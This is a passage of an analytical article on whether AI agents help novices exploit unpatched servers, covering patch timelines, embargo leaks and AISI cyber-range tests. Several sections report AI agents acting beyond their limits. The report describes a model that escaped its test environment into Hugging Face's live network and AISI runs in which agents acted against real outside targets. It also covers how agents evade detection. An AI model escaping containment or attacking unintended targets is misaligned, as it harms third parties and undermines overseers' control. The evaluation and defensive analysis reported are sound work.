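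The analysis also does not cover people who used another company's model, or an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The PaperCut attacker, who used a DeepSeek model, would not have appeared in it.

The highest-scoring account, at 100 out of 100, belonged to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude Code did most of the work, while people set the direction and controlled the final theft of data. The group used an unremarkable number of techniques, but it stood out because it had built a system that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack. Building such a system took skill in 2025. By the autumn of 2026, anyone could download software for the same purpose, which may be the more important change for novices.

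### Why a successful novice would be hard to recognise

Court cases are a better source on skill, because police can question suspects and seize their computers. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court gave a suspended prison sentence to a 25-year-old man with no background in IT who had used chatbots to help write malicious software. In February 2025 Tokyo police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 over computer break-ins at the phone company Rakuten Mobile. Police said the boys had used other people's login details and a program they had improved with ChatGPT.

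These cases show that inexperienced people try to commit crimes with AI, as the fourth premise of the "matter of time" argument requires. Neither case involved exploiting an unpatched flaw, and both date from before capable AI agents existed. Prosecutions are also slow, so a novice who broke into a server in October 2026 might not appear in court until 2027 or later. Criminals who make mistakes are the ones who get caught, so court cases probably overstate the share of beginners among criminals.

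Criminal forums, where researchers can read what would-be attackers ask each other, have a similar bias towards beginners, because beginners ask more questions. People on them also exaggerate, especially when they have something to sell. A novice who gets what they need from an agent has no reason to post, so successful novices could be disappearing from the forums even as their numbers grow.

It is getting harder to tell from an attack who carried it out. Investigators used to judge attackers partly by the quality and range of their tools. The median account in Anthropic's analysis used 16 distinct techniques, which five years ago might have pointed to a well-resourced group, according to Guru and colleagues. AWS could tell that the FortiGate attacker had little skill mainly because the attacker kept failing and recorded the failures. If an AI agent had fixed the failed exploits, AWS would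 have found far fewer failures, and the same person might have looked like a professional.

This limits what anyone can conclude from the lack of a confirmed case. Suppose investigators establish the operator's skill in one in 20 successful campaigns, and novices have carried out ten. The chance that none of the ten has been identified is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If novices had carried out 100, the chance would drop to 0.6%. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and the true figure could be lower for attacks on small victims. But on assumptions like these, a handful of novices could easily have done it already without a confirmed case, while the lack of one would be much harder to explain if novices were doing it routinely.

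## Does patching keep ahead of exploitation?

Patching mostly keeps ahead of exploitation on phones, browsers and other products that update themselves, but it often falls behind on the servers and network equipment that organisations update by hand. Attackers now tend to exploit a flaw within days of it becoming public, if not before, while many organisations take weeks or months to install the fix.

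The argument for relying on patches is strong. Once an owner has patched a flaw, an exploit for it fails, however good the attacker's AI is. Phones, browsers and most home computers install updates automatically, usually within days, so an attacker who builds an exploit from a published fix has little time to use it on ordinary people. Software makers can also use AI to find a flaw before attackers do, draft a patch and send it to every customer.

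Consumer software seems to be getting harder to attack. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* quotes Google researchers as saying that detected exploitation of browsers fell to "historical lows" that year. But the researchers counted zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch is available, so browsers' other protections probably explain the fall better than quick updates do.

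Most flaws also never lead to a known attack. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed between January and August 2026. Even among flaws disclosed in 2023 that had a public exploit or demonstration, Mandiant, Google's incident response business, knew of no attack on 72%, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024).

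Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several public catalogues, counted 674 newly listed as exploited, although attacks on some of those may have begun years earlier. Both counts are minimums because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

### From 63 days to minus seven

Mandiant measures time to exploit from the release of a patch to the first known attack. The average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025, which would put the first attack a week before the patch.

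The average includes zero-days, which pull it down, so owners may still have time to patch known flaws. In 2023, Mandiant counted 97 zero-days and 41 flaws that attackers first used after a patch was available.

Suppose attackers always exploit zero-days 30 days before the patch and known flaws 40 days after it. With three zero-days and seven known flaws, exploitation comes on average 19 days after the patch. With seven zero-days and three known flaws, it comes on average nine days before. The average falls by 28 days because the share of zero-days is larger, even though attackers are no faster at exploiting either kind of flaw.

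The mix of zero-days and known flaws doesn't explain everything, because Mandiant also found attackers exploiting known flaws sooner. The share of zero-days also seems to have barely changed, from 70% in 2023 to 71% in 2025, when Google tracked 90 zero-days and counted 127 exploited flaws in total. If the counts are comparable, the further drop in time to exploit from five days to −7 must have come from attackers using zero-days longer before the patch, using known flaws sooner after it, or both.

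A few slow cases can also distort an average. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives the time between a flaw's publication and the date CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed it as exploited. The mean was 28.5 days in 2025, but the median was only five. Both had fallen from 2024, when they were 61 and 8.5 days, so the speed-up was probably real.

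In the 2023 data, most owners had some time to patch known flaws. Exploitation was most likely to start within a month of the patch, and nearly all of it had started within six months. More recent data suggests that owners have much less time. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers tried 36% of them within a day of publication, 27% in the next six days and 22% later in the first month.

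Such figures somewhat exaggerate attackers' speed. They leave out flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and a flaw published in June can only appear in data that ends in June if attackers exploited it quickly. Some flaws published in 2026 will not be exploited until 2027 or later.

AI agents can't have caused most of the fall in Mandiant's average. It fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that fall had happened by 2023, before Fang's group tested GPT-4 on known vulnerabilities. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that Mandiant does not consider even 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". The phone company Verizon, which publishes a large annual study of data breaches, disagrees. In a statement quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, Verizon wrote that attackers' use of AI was shrinking the time for defence "from months to mere hours". That may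 describe some attacks in 2026, but most of the fall in Mandiant's average happened earlier.

AI is a more plausible cause of the rise in exploitation in 2026. Google's figures imply that attackers exploited about three known flaws a month in 2025 and six to seven a month in the first eight months of 2026, as one would expect if AI had made it easier to develop exploits from patches. But software makers disclosed far more flaws in 2026, so attackers had more to choose from. Rapid7 found AI use in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). The true share could be considerably higher, because an AI-written exploit may look like any other.

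### A thousand servers

An invented example shows how much the timing of an exploit matters. Suppose that 1,000 servers on the internet have the same flaw, and that every 30 days their owners patch half of those that remain. After *t* days, the number still unpatched is

1,000 × 2^(−*t*/30).

If an exploit arrives on day 30, 500 servers are still unpatched. The number is about 912 if it arrives on day 4 and about 977 if it arrives on day 1. The table also includes one group of servers whose owners patch much faster and another whose owners patch much more slowly.

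| Owners patch half of the remaining servers every | Unpatched on day 30 | Unpatched on day 4 | Unpatched on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | 0 | 63 | 500 |
| 30 days | 500 | 912 | 977 |
| year | 945 | 992 | 998 |

When exploits speed up from a month to four days, owners who patch over a month have 412 more servers exposed, while those who patch daily have only 63 more. A further speedup from four days to one exposes another 437 of the daily patchers' servers, but just 65 more of the monthly patchers'. An AI that cuts exploit development from days to hours would therefore mostly hurt careful owners who used to be safe.

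Developing exploits faster makes almost no difference to the group that patches slowest, because 945 of its servers were already exposed to an exploit that took a month to develop. Attackers still try old flaws, and Zero Day Clock's data for the first week of September 2026 included attempts on flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019.

A novice who attacks a forgotten server can take as long as they like. AI could give them more flaws to choose from, including old ones that ready-made tools never covered, so a server may become easier to break into years after its owner missed the patch.

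That opportunity shrinks as even slow owners eventually patch or replace their machines. In the slowest group, 250 of the 1,000 servers would still be unpatched after two years. The Five Eyes agencies found that attackers have the most success with flaws within two years of disclosure, according to Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024).

Real organisations are slower than the middle group in the example. In Verizon's 2026 report, the median time to fully patch a flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had fully patched only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. The 43-day median presumably covers only completed patches, so the typical delay is probably longer.

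Organisations that measure their patching may also be better at it than those that don't. Tenable, which supplied data for Verizon's report, sells software that finds unpatched systems, and a clinic that has forgotten one of its servers is unlikely to be paying for it.

### Why owners wait

Organisations patched more in 2025 but still fell behind. Security Point Break (2026) reports from Verizon's data that they proactively fixed 63.7 million vulnerability instances (one flaw on one machine), about 30% more than in the previous year. But the number of instances rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. The median organisation also had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch, up from 11.

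Updates can break things, so owners test them first, which takes time. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike installed automatically and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Suppose one update in 100 breaks something important, and an owner who waits two weeks will hear about it from others first. If attackers exploit only one flaw in 431, waiting looks sensible by frequency alone. But a break-in can do far more harm than a morning without the appointment system, and attackers target some products much more than others, so the average is a poor guide for an internet-facing server.

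Many updates also require a restart, and a hospital or factory may have only one machine for a job that can't stop. Even if the update passes its test, the technician may have to wait for the next maintenance period to install it.

Some devices have no patch because the maker has stopped supporting them. SQ Magazine reports the NCSC's advice that owners may have to replace such equipment, which takes money as well as a technician. Owners are also often slow to patch network equipment that is still supported. Verizon's previous report covered flaws that attackers had used in VPN systems, which let staff connect from outside, and in other internet-facing appliances. Owners had fully patched barely half of these flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*.

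Owners also can't patch equipment they don't know about. New Zealand's government cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, advises organisations to start by identifying which systems they have and which of them anyone can reach from the internet.

An AI agent could help with parts of patching, such as listing an organisation's machines or testing an update overnight on a copy of a hospital's appointment system. It can't give the hospital a spare scanner or pay for a new firewall, so delays caused by tight budgets and the need to avoid downtime will probably shrink more slowly than the time attackers need to exploit a flaw.

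### When a fix or a rumour gives the flaw away

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and agree on an embargo, in which everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until a patch is ready. This works only if outsiders can't find the flaw in the meantime, which is hard to guarantee in open-source projects, where programmers work in public. Epoch's Firefox experiment showed how a model can start from a public fix, and a vaguer hint may be enough.

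*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. His own agents found an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before a public patch was available. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, commented in August that this speed seemed incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes.

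A rumour helps because it indicates where to look and that there is a flaw to find. If it narrows the search from 500 components to five, the agent has about a hundredth of the code to examine, and it has a reason to continue after the first failure. But a single expert's experience doesn't show how often this works. Madhavapeddy also knew how to direct the agents and could tell when they had found the right flaw. A novice could repeat a rumour to an agent just as easily, but might not recognise a wrong answer.

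The largest test of the embargo system so far came in October 2026. It involved PHP, a programming language that runs on some 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). In 2024, researchers had found several PHP bugs that stayed unfixed because nobody seemed able to exploit them. In 2026, researchers at the company Calif used AI to help build working exploits, and told the PHP Foundation.

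The project planned to announce the flaws and release the patches together, but details leaked first (Alspach, *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, 2026). Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, and the patches came out on 21 October. Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked against real systems (EconoTimes, *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts*, 2026).

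Mass exploitation attempts began shortly after the patches were available, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). The attempts soon ran into the millions (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*). Many website operators spent the first day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the update and how to check that it had installed (InfoQ, 2026, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*).

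Even so, Whittaker concluded on 30 October that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". This is good evidence for the defenders' side, since the flaws were serious, the software was widely used and attackers had started early. The reason the damage was limited is less clear. Companies that host many websites may have helped by patching quickly, or the exploits may have been unreliable. Millions of attempts can also come from a few attackers repeating the same attack.

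On 19 November, PHP released patches for seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Even owners who had patched everything within hours in October had to patch again.

PHP's bugs had been public but unfixed for two years because experts thought they were harmless. Other projects have long lists of bugs dismissed for the same reason, and attackers can read those lists. Models that can turn a crash into a working exploit will make some of those judgements wrong.

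### Can defenders speed up?

Anthropic, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI, through Daybreak, are giving defenders early access to their strongest models so that software makers can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* states that Mythos has already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a joint post by AISI and Britain's NCSC, suggests also using AI to investigate threats and automate the response to them.

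So far, defenders may be getting more out of AI than attackers are. In July 2026, the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited just 1% of the flaws AI had discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

But finding a flaw protects only the people who install the patch. Markovic describes a flaw that an AI research agent found in a remote-support product. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within seven. If nobody else would have found the flaw for years, disclosure made owners who patched on the first day safer but put those who never patched in more danger. AI-assisted fixing therefore tends to widen the security gap between well-run and neglected systems.

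It also creates more work for people who are already behind. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how flaws have been reported faster than maintainers can fix them. The backlog led HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty and the project behind cURL, a widely used download tool, to close programmes for reporting flaws. A model that writes a good patch along with its report would help, but a maintainer still has to check the patch before sending it to millions of machines.

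Official deadlines are meant to shorten patching delays. In 2021, CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix newly listed flaws within two weeks by default. It now allows much less time for some flaws. In July 2025, it gave agencies one day to fix a flaw in Citrix's remote-access equipment.

In the server example, if owners install a patch at an even pace over 14 days, 714 of the 1,000 servers are still exposed on day 4 and none on day 30. With a three-day deadline, none are exposed on day 4, but 667 still are on day 1. Deadlines are therefore good at protecting servers that owners would otherwise leave unpatched for months. To beat exploits that arrive within hours, organisations would have to install updates almost as soon as they are released.

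Software makers can also keep a security fix private until it is ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend. They note that Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If fixes become public at random times in a weekly cycle and ship in the next release, they wait three and a half days on average, and 71% wait longer than two days, the most time Epoch's model needed. Weekly releases therefore help, but shipping a fix on the day it becomes public is much safer.

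Keeping fixes private means fewer volunteers can check an open-source project's changes for mistakes. It also closes only the patch gap. The patching delay remains just as dangerous, because once the update is out, anyone can compare it with the old version, as the PaperCut attacker's agents did.

Server owners who can't install an update quickly can use virtual patching, which puts a temporary filter in front of the server to block known attacks on the flaw. CrowdSec sends such filters to hundreds of thousands of servers that run its free software. A filter may miss a new version of the attack, but it doesn't require a restart and can give technicians time to test the update.

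### What reaches a small organisation

Small organisations get most of these benefits indirectly, if at all. Glasswing and Daybreak help a dental clinic only if the maker of its appointment software, or of the components inside it, uses the models to find and fix flaws. Even makers can have trouble getting access. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy wrote that "mom and pop" maintainers did not yet have frontier models, and asked Glasswing to let the OCaml team in.

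CISA's patching deadlines bind federal agencies but not private dental clinics. According to SQ Magazine, more frequent patches will put the most pressure on smaller organisations, whose budgets often can't keep up. That seems right for any clinic that runs its own server.

A small organisation probably gains most from having someone else do the patching. Markovic notes that when AI finds flaws in software offered over the internet, the companies that run it often fix them directly on their own machines, without publishing them as numbered vulnerabilities. If the appointment system had run on the maker's computers, the maker could have repaired the missing permission check for all three clinics in one evening. But the clinics would then depend on that company, and a single break-in there could expose the patients of every clinic.

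If an organization has to keep a server, taking it off the internet may be cheaper than patching it faster. NCSC New Zealand advises doing this wherever possible, and it also gives some protection against flaws that have no patch. A clinic that has lost track of its equipment needs to list it first, because staff can't disconnect a server they don't know exists.

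## How far does automation get against a defended network?

The best AI models can take over a simulated company network with strong protections if nobody responds to the attack. It is much less clear how they would do against a security team that notices an intruder and tries to stop it. In real attacks, ordinary defences have stopped some agents, and most agents so far have been easy to detect.

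Patching is only one of a network's defenses. Suppose an attacker gets into a hospital's forgotten web server through an old flaw, but the server holds nothing valuable. To steal patient records, the attacker has to find the machines that hold them, get login details that work there and copy the data out. A well-run hospital makes each of these steps harder. It separates the web server from the rest of the network, limits what each account can reach, and installs endpoint protection, software that blocks suspicious activity on each machine. It also pays people to read the alerts and cut off intruders. So someone can accept that AI can exploit published flaws and still doubt that a novice would achieve much with it.

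Long attacks give defenders many chances to stop them. If an attack takes 32 steps after entry and defenders have a 5% chance of stopping the intruder at each one, the attacker finishes 19% of the time (0.95^32). If defenders have a 2% chance at each step, the attacker finishes 52% of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the defenders' advantage, because a team that misses one step will often miss the next for the same reason, such as being asleep.

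### From three runs in ten to every run

AISI has measured this part of an attack with cyber ranges. The range it has used most, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the site's ordinary computer network, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

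In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The increase from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck with so few attempts, although the first successes on Cooling Tower also suggest improvement. By the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

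Neither of these ranges had significant defences. AISI then spent five months building a harder one with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The new range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has three separately managed parts, encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated endpoint protection and a dedicated computer for administrators. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. The model started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrator control of the research part.

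AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two models did this in every run they completed.

| Reported | Range | Model | Runs solved | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | None |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | None |
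| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Strong, but nobody responding |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | Strong, but nobody responding |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Strong, but nobody responding |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. For comparison, AISI said a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, which never finished it.

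The improvement probably doesn't come from letting the models use more tokens, the small pieces of text that they read and write. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million, fewer than the 100 million AISI allowed on the much easier range in April. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges.

GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly take over an undefended network but failed every attempt on Zero Energy, which is evidence that strong protections work. But they did not hold for long. AISI was already testing with GPT-5.6 Sol in late July, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in mid-November. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

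### Nobody was on duty

Zero Energy had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to alerts. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists this among AISI's own caveats. Endpoint protection could block some actions automatically, but nobody investigated those blocks or disconnected the machine the attack was coming from.

A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected inner systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login details because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

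Some differences from a real company made the range harder to attack. It had no real users who might give away a password, and no forgotten old equipment. Security specialists spent five months on it, so it was probably built much more carefully than a typical company network. The lack of responders is therefore a better reason for doubt than the fact that the network was artificial.

Responders would have had time to act in most of these runs. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra gives a team that watches its network around the clock 15 hours to interrupt it. But a team that works office hours would miss an attack that started at six on a Friday evening, since it would be over by half past nine on Saturday morning. Weaker networks can be compromised much faster, as some PaperCut victims' networks were within minutes.

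AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the test. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although it thinks a person steering the agent could improve the results.

### Why researchers want live opponents

A test can distinguish between models only if they sometimes fail. By May, the best models were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrower set of hacking exercises, even with a tight limit on tokens. Without the limit, AISI could no longer calculate how long a task had to be before the models became unreliable. In April, it had predicted the same problem for ranges without defences, and in June Sperisen and colleagues concluded that capture-the-flag exercises might also be close to becoming too easy to distinguish between models. Zero Energy was meant to be harder, but it can't show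 which of two models is better at breaking in if both get perfect scores.

A test with active defenders could show how long an agent goes unnoticed, whether it can detect that it has been noticed, and whether it can recover after losing access to a machine, none of which these results measure. It would also penalise carelessness. AISI's earlier ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts, so a reckless agent could get the same score as a cautious one, even though defenders on a real network might cut off the reckless one in the first hour.

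Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests are more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Testing a single model over eleven runs of 42.6 hours would take roughly 470 hours of a defending team's time. The defenders would also know what to expect after the first run, so a fair comparison would need new people or a new network each time. An AI defender would be cheaper and could start fresh in every run, but a high score for the attacking model might only mean that the defender was bad.

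In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy added automated protection but not real-time incident response.

Some of the closest evidence comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which Irregular, a company that tests AI models, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. This suggests that models can get better at breaking in without getting better at avoiding detection, though it is only one comparison between two models.

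Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI's result, in which the same model took over Zero Energy every time. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and the configuration mistake in Zero Energy may have helped the model. AISI's models also had a long time to work. If Irregular is right about its targets, GPT-6 Astra still cannot break into some well-protected systems.

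Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) goes further, stating that a leading model can carry out a whole attack on "a real network". A real network may not be a defended one, and Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services. Its stronger example is a July 2026 incident in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that an agent can get into a working company's systems, but we can't tell from one success how often agents fail.

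### What has stopped agents in real attacks

Ordinary defences have stopped some agents in practice. In the PaperCut campaign, GreyNoise saw a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests, stop the attacker at a server that appeared vulnerable. The attacker who broke into FortiGate firewalls earlier in the year gave up on well-defended networks and moved on to easier ones. The small number of full takeovers in the PaperCut campaign is weaker evidence that the victims' defences worked, because the attacker had not yet followed up on every break-in.

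The NCSC has probably seen more incidents than any single company has described. According to Martin, it said in November that attacks using current agent software are noisy and therefore easy to detect. This makes sense because the software tries every machine, where a person might try only the three most promising, and each attempt can set off an alert. The NCSC added that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

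Agencies can only describe the attacks that somebody noticed, though. If one agent in five were quiet enough to avoid detection, the NCSC's cases would still consist almost entirely of noisy ones. The agency warned that easy detection "may not always be the case", since the makers of future attack software could prioritize stealth. Irregular's flat evasion score gives some reason to think that stealth won't improve automatically as models do, but developers may not have been trying to improve it.

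An alert also does nothing unless somebody acts on it. Large companies can have people on duty all night, and smaller ones could in principle use AI instead. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, said in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that a defender's mistakes can do more harm. An attacker loses a few minutes if an agent wrongly decides that a machine is vulnerable, but patients miss their treatment if a hospital's agent wrongly decides that the appointment system is under attack and shuts it down.

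### An agent that nobody is supervising

These limits matter more to a novice than to an expert. An experienced attacker who trips an alarm can recognise it and stop. A novice sees only that the agent has stopped making progress, which could be because of a failed exploit, a firewall or a security team watching every command. A novice who doesn't know which will probably tell the agent to keep trying. The agent in Yu's experiment also needed the most help from experienced testers in the stage after a break-in.

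A novice may also fail to notice when an agent attacks somebody else. AISI had this problem itself when it ran two hacking challenges 122 times from 25 to 28 July 2026, using models with internet access and some of their safeguards switched off. In August, AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in ten of the runs took action against real people and organisations outside the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions failed, and AISI knew of no harm from them, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes.

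One possible cause AISI listed was that it had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but a novice is unlikely to write better instructions than AISI's, which were written by people who test AI agents for a living. The agents' behaviour was more severe than even these testers had anticipated, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

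Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. At that rate, an agent run 12 times would have a 64% chance of going after an unintended target at least once. The rate will vary a lot between models and tasks, and an attacker may not care about the extra victim. But each unintended target is another chance to be noticed. A novice who aims at a small clinic with no security staff could end up attacking a company with a large security team.

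Once AISI discovered what had happened, it paused its riskiest evaluations. Before resuming most of them around 1 October, it added live monitoring of each run and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An expert attacker could set up similar controls. A novice who leaves an agent running overnight has no such controls and might not understand the logs in the morning.

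### Plenty of networks have no defenders

But a novice only needs to find a victim without a security team. In the dental example, the third clinic has a server that everyone has forgotten, so nobody reads its alerts. The patient records are on that same flawed server, so the attacker wouldn't have to spread through the network. Layered defences can't do much when the valuable data is on the first machine an attacker reaches.

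AISI's early results are worrying for small organisations, even for attacks that go further. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. Many real networks are like this. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly through basic methods such as reusing exposed login details.

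Open-weight models were further behind closed models on whole networks than on single exercises. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5. A full-length run cost only about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, but repeating runs doesn't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task. An expert could help with either problem, but a novice could at best help with the second.

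If open-weight models stay about seven months behind on ranges, one that can finish The Last Ones should have appeared around November 2026. This is a rough guess, because open-weight models may not match the jump that Mythos Preview made. But real networks may be at risk even from models that do poorly on ranges. The PaperCut attacker's agents ran a DeepSeek model and still took control of 12 networks, possibly because those networks were easier than The Last Ones, or because an experienced attacker was directing the agents.

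A novice still has to find the undefended targets. An outsider can often see which software version a server runs, but usually can't tell whether anyone is monitoring it. Someone who attacks vulnerable servers at random will hit some that have defenders, and the more servers they try, the more likely one of those defenders is to report them. A novice is therefore more likely to go unnoticed by breaking into a few neglected servers than by attacking hundreds of organisations.

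## Is it worth an attacker's money and risk?

Breaking into unpatched systems with AI is probably still a poor way for a novice to make money. AI has made exploits cheap, but it helps much less with collecting the money and avoiding arrest. The attack makes more sense for experienced criminals, who already know how to get paid, and for people who aren't after money.

Attackers have always ignored most of the flaws they could use. The usual figure, that they have exploited about 6% of published flaws, comes from Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024), a study with FIRST, an association of security teams. It found evidence of attacks on 13,807 of the 237,687 flaws published by 31 May 2024, or 5.8%. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) still puts the figure at roughly 5–7%.

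Attackers made little use of most of those flaws. Cyentia Institute found that half of them never appeared in attacks on more than one in 5,000 organisations.

Lower figures from 2026 measure different things. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) divides the number of flaws newly known to be exploited by the number newly published, a ratio that fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Google's 0.23% covers only flaws disclosed in 2026, which attackers had at most eight months to use. The three figures therefore don't show that exploitation has collapsed since 2024.

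Attackers seem to have left many flaws alone in 2025 even after someone else had written an exploit. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploit code for 10,480 of the flaws numbered that year. During the year, it added about 420 flaws with 2025 numbers to its list of exploited flaws, equal to 4% of the number with exploit code. Some of the code was AI-generated and didn't work, so the share for working exploits is probably higher.

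### Why attackers leave most flaws alone

In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin thinks attackers' shortage of time is the main reason that far fewer flaws are exploited than are rated critical, and expects this gap to disappear once AI writes the exploits. Chauvin notes that CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, while about 4,000 new flaws were rated critical, a 17-fold gap. With VulnCheck's list of 884 exploited flaws, the gap is only about 4.5-fold.

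Another explanation is that most flaws aren't worth using. Root Evidence (2026), a security company, argues that criminals run a business and expand only the attacks that work. A flaw may affect a product that few people use, or require a login that the attacker doesn't have. An attacker with one reliable way into a company also gains little from finding ten more.

Much exploitation may also go unseen. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against servers it had deliberately left vulnerable. Garrity reports that only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list.

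These explanations predict different things once exploits become cheap:

| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Attackers lacked time | They use many more flaws, including old ones they had skipped |
| Most flaws aren't worth using | They keep to the same kinds of flaws, perhaps attacking sooner or hitting more victims |
| Much exploitation goes unseen | The recorded number depends on how hard defenders look, and may miss a real rise |

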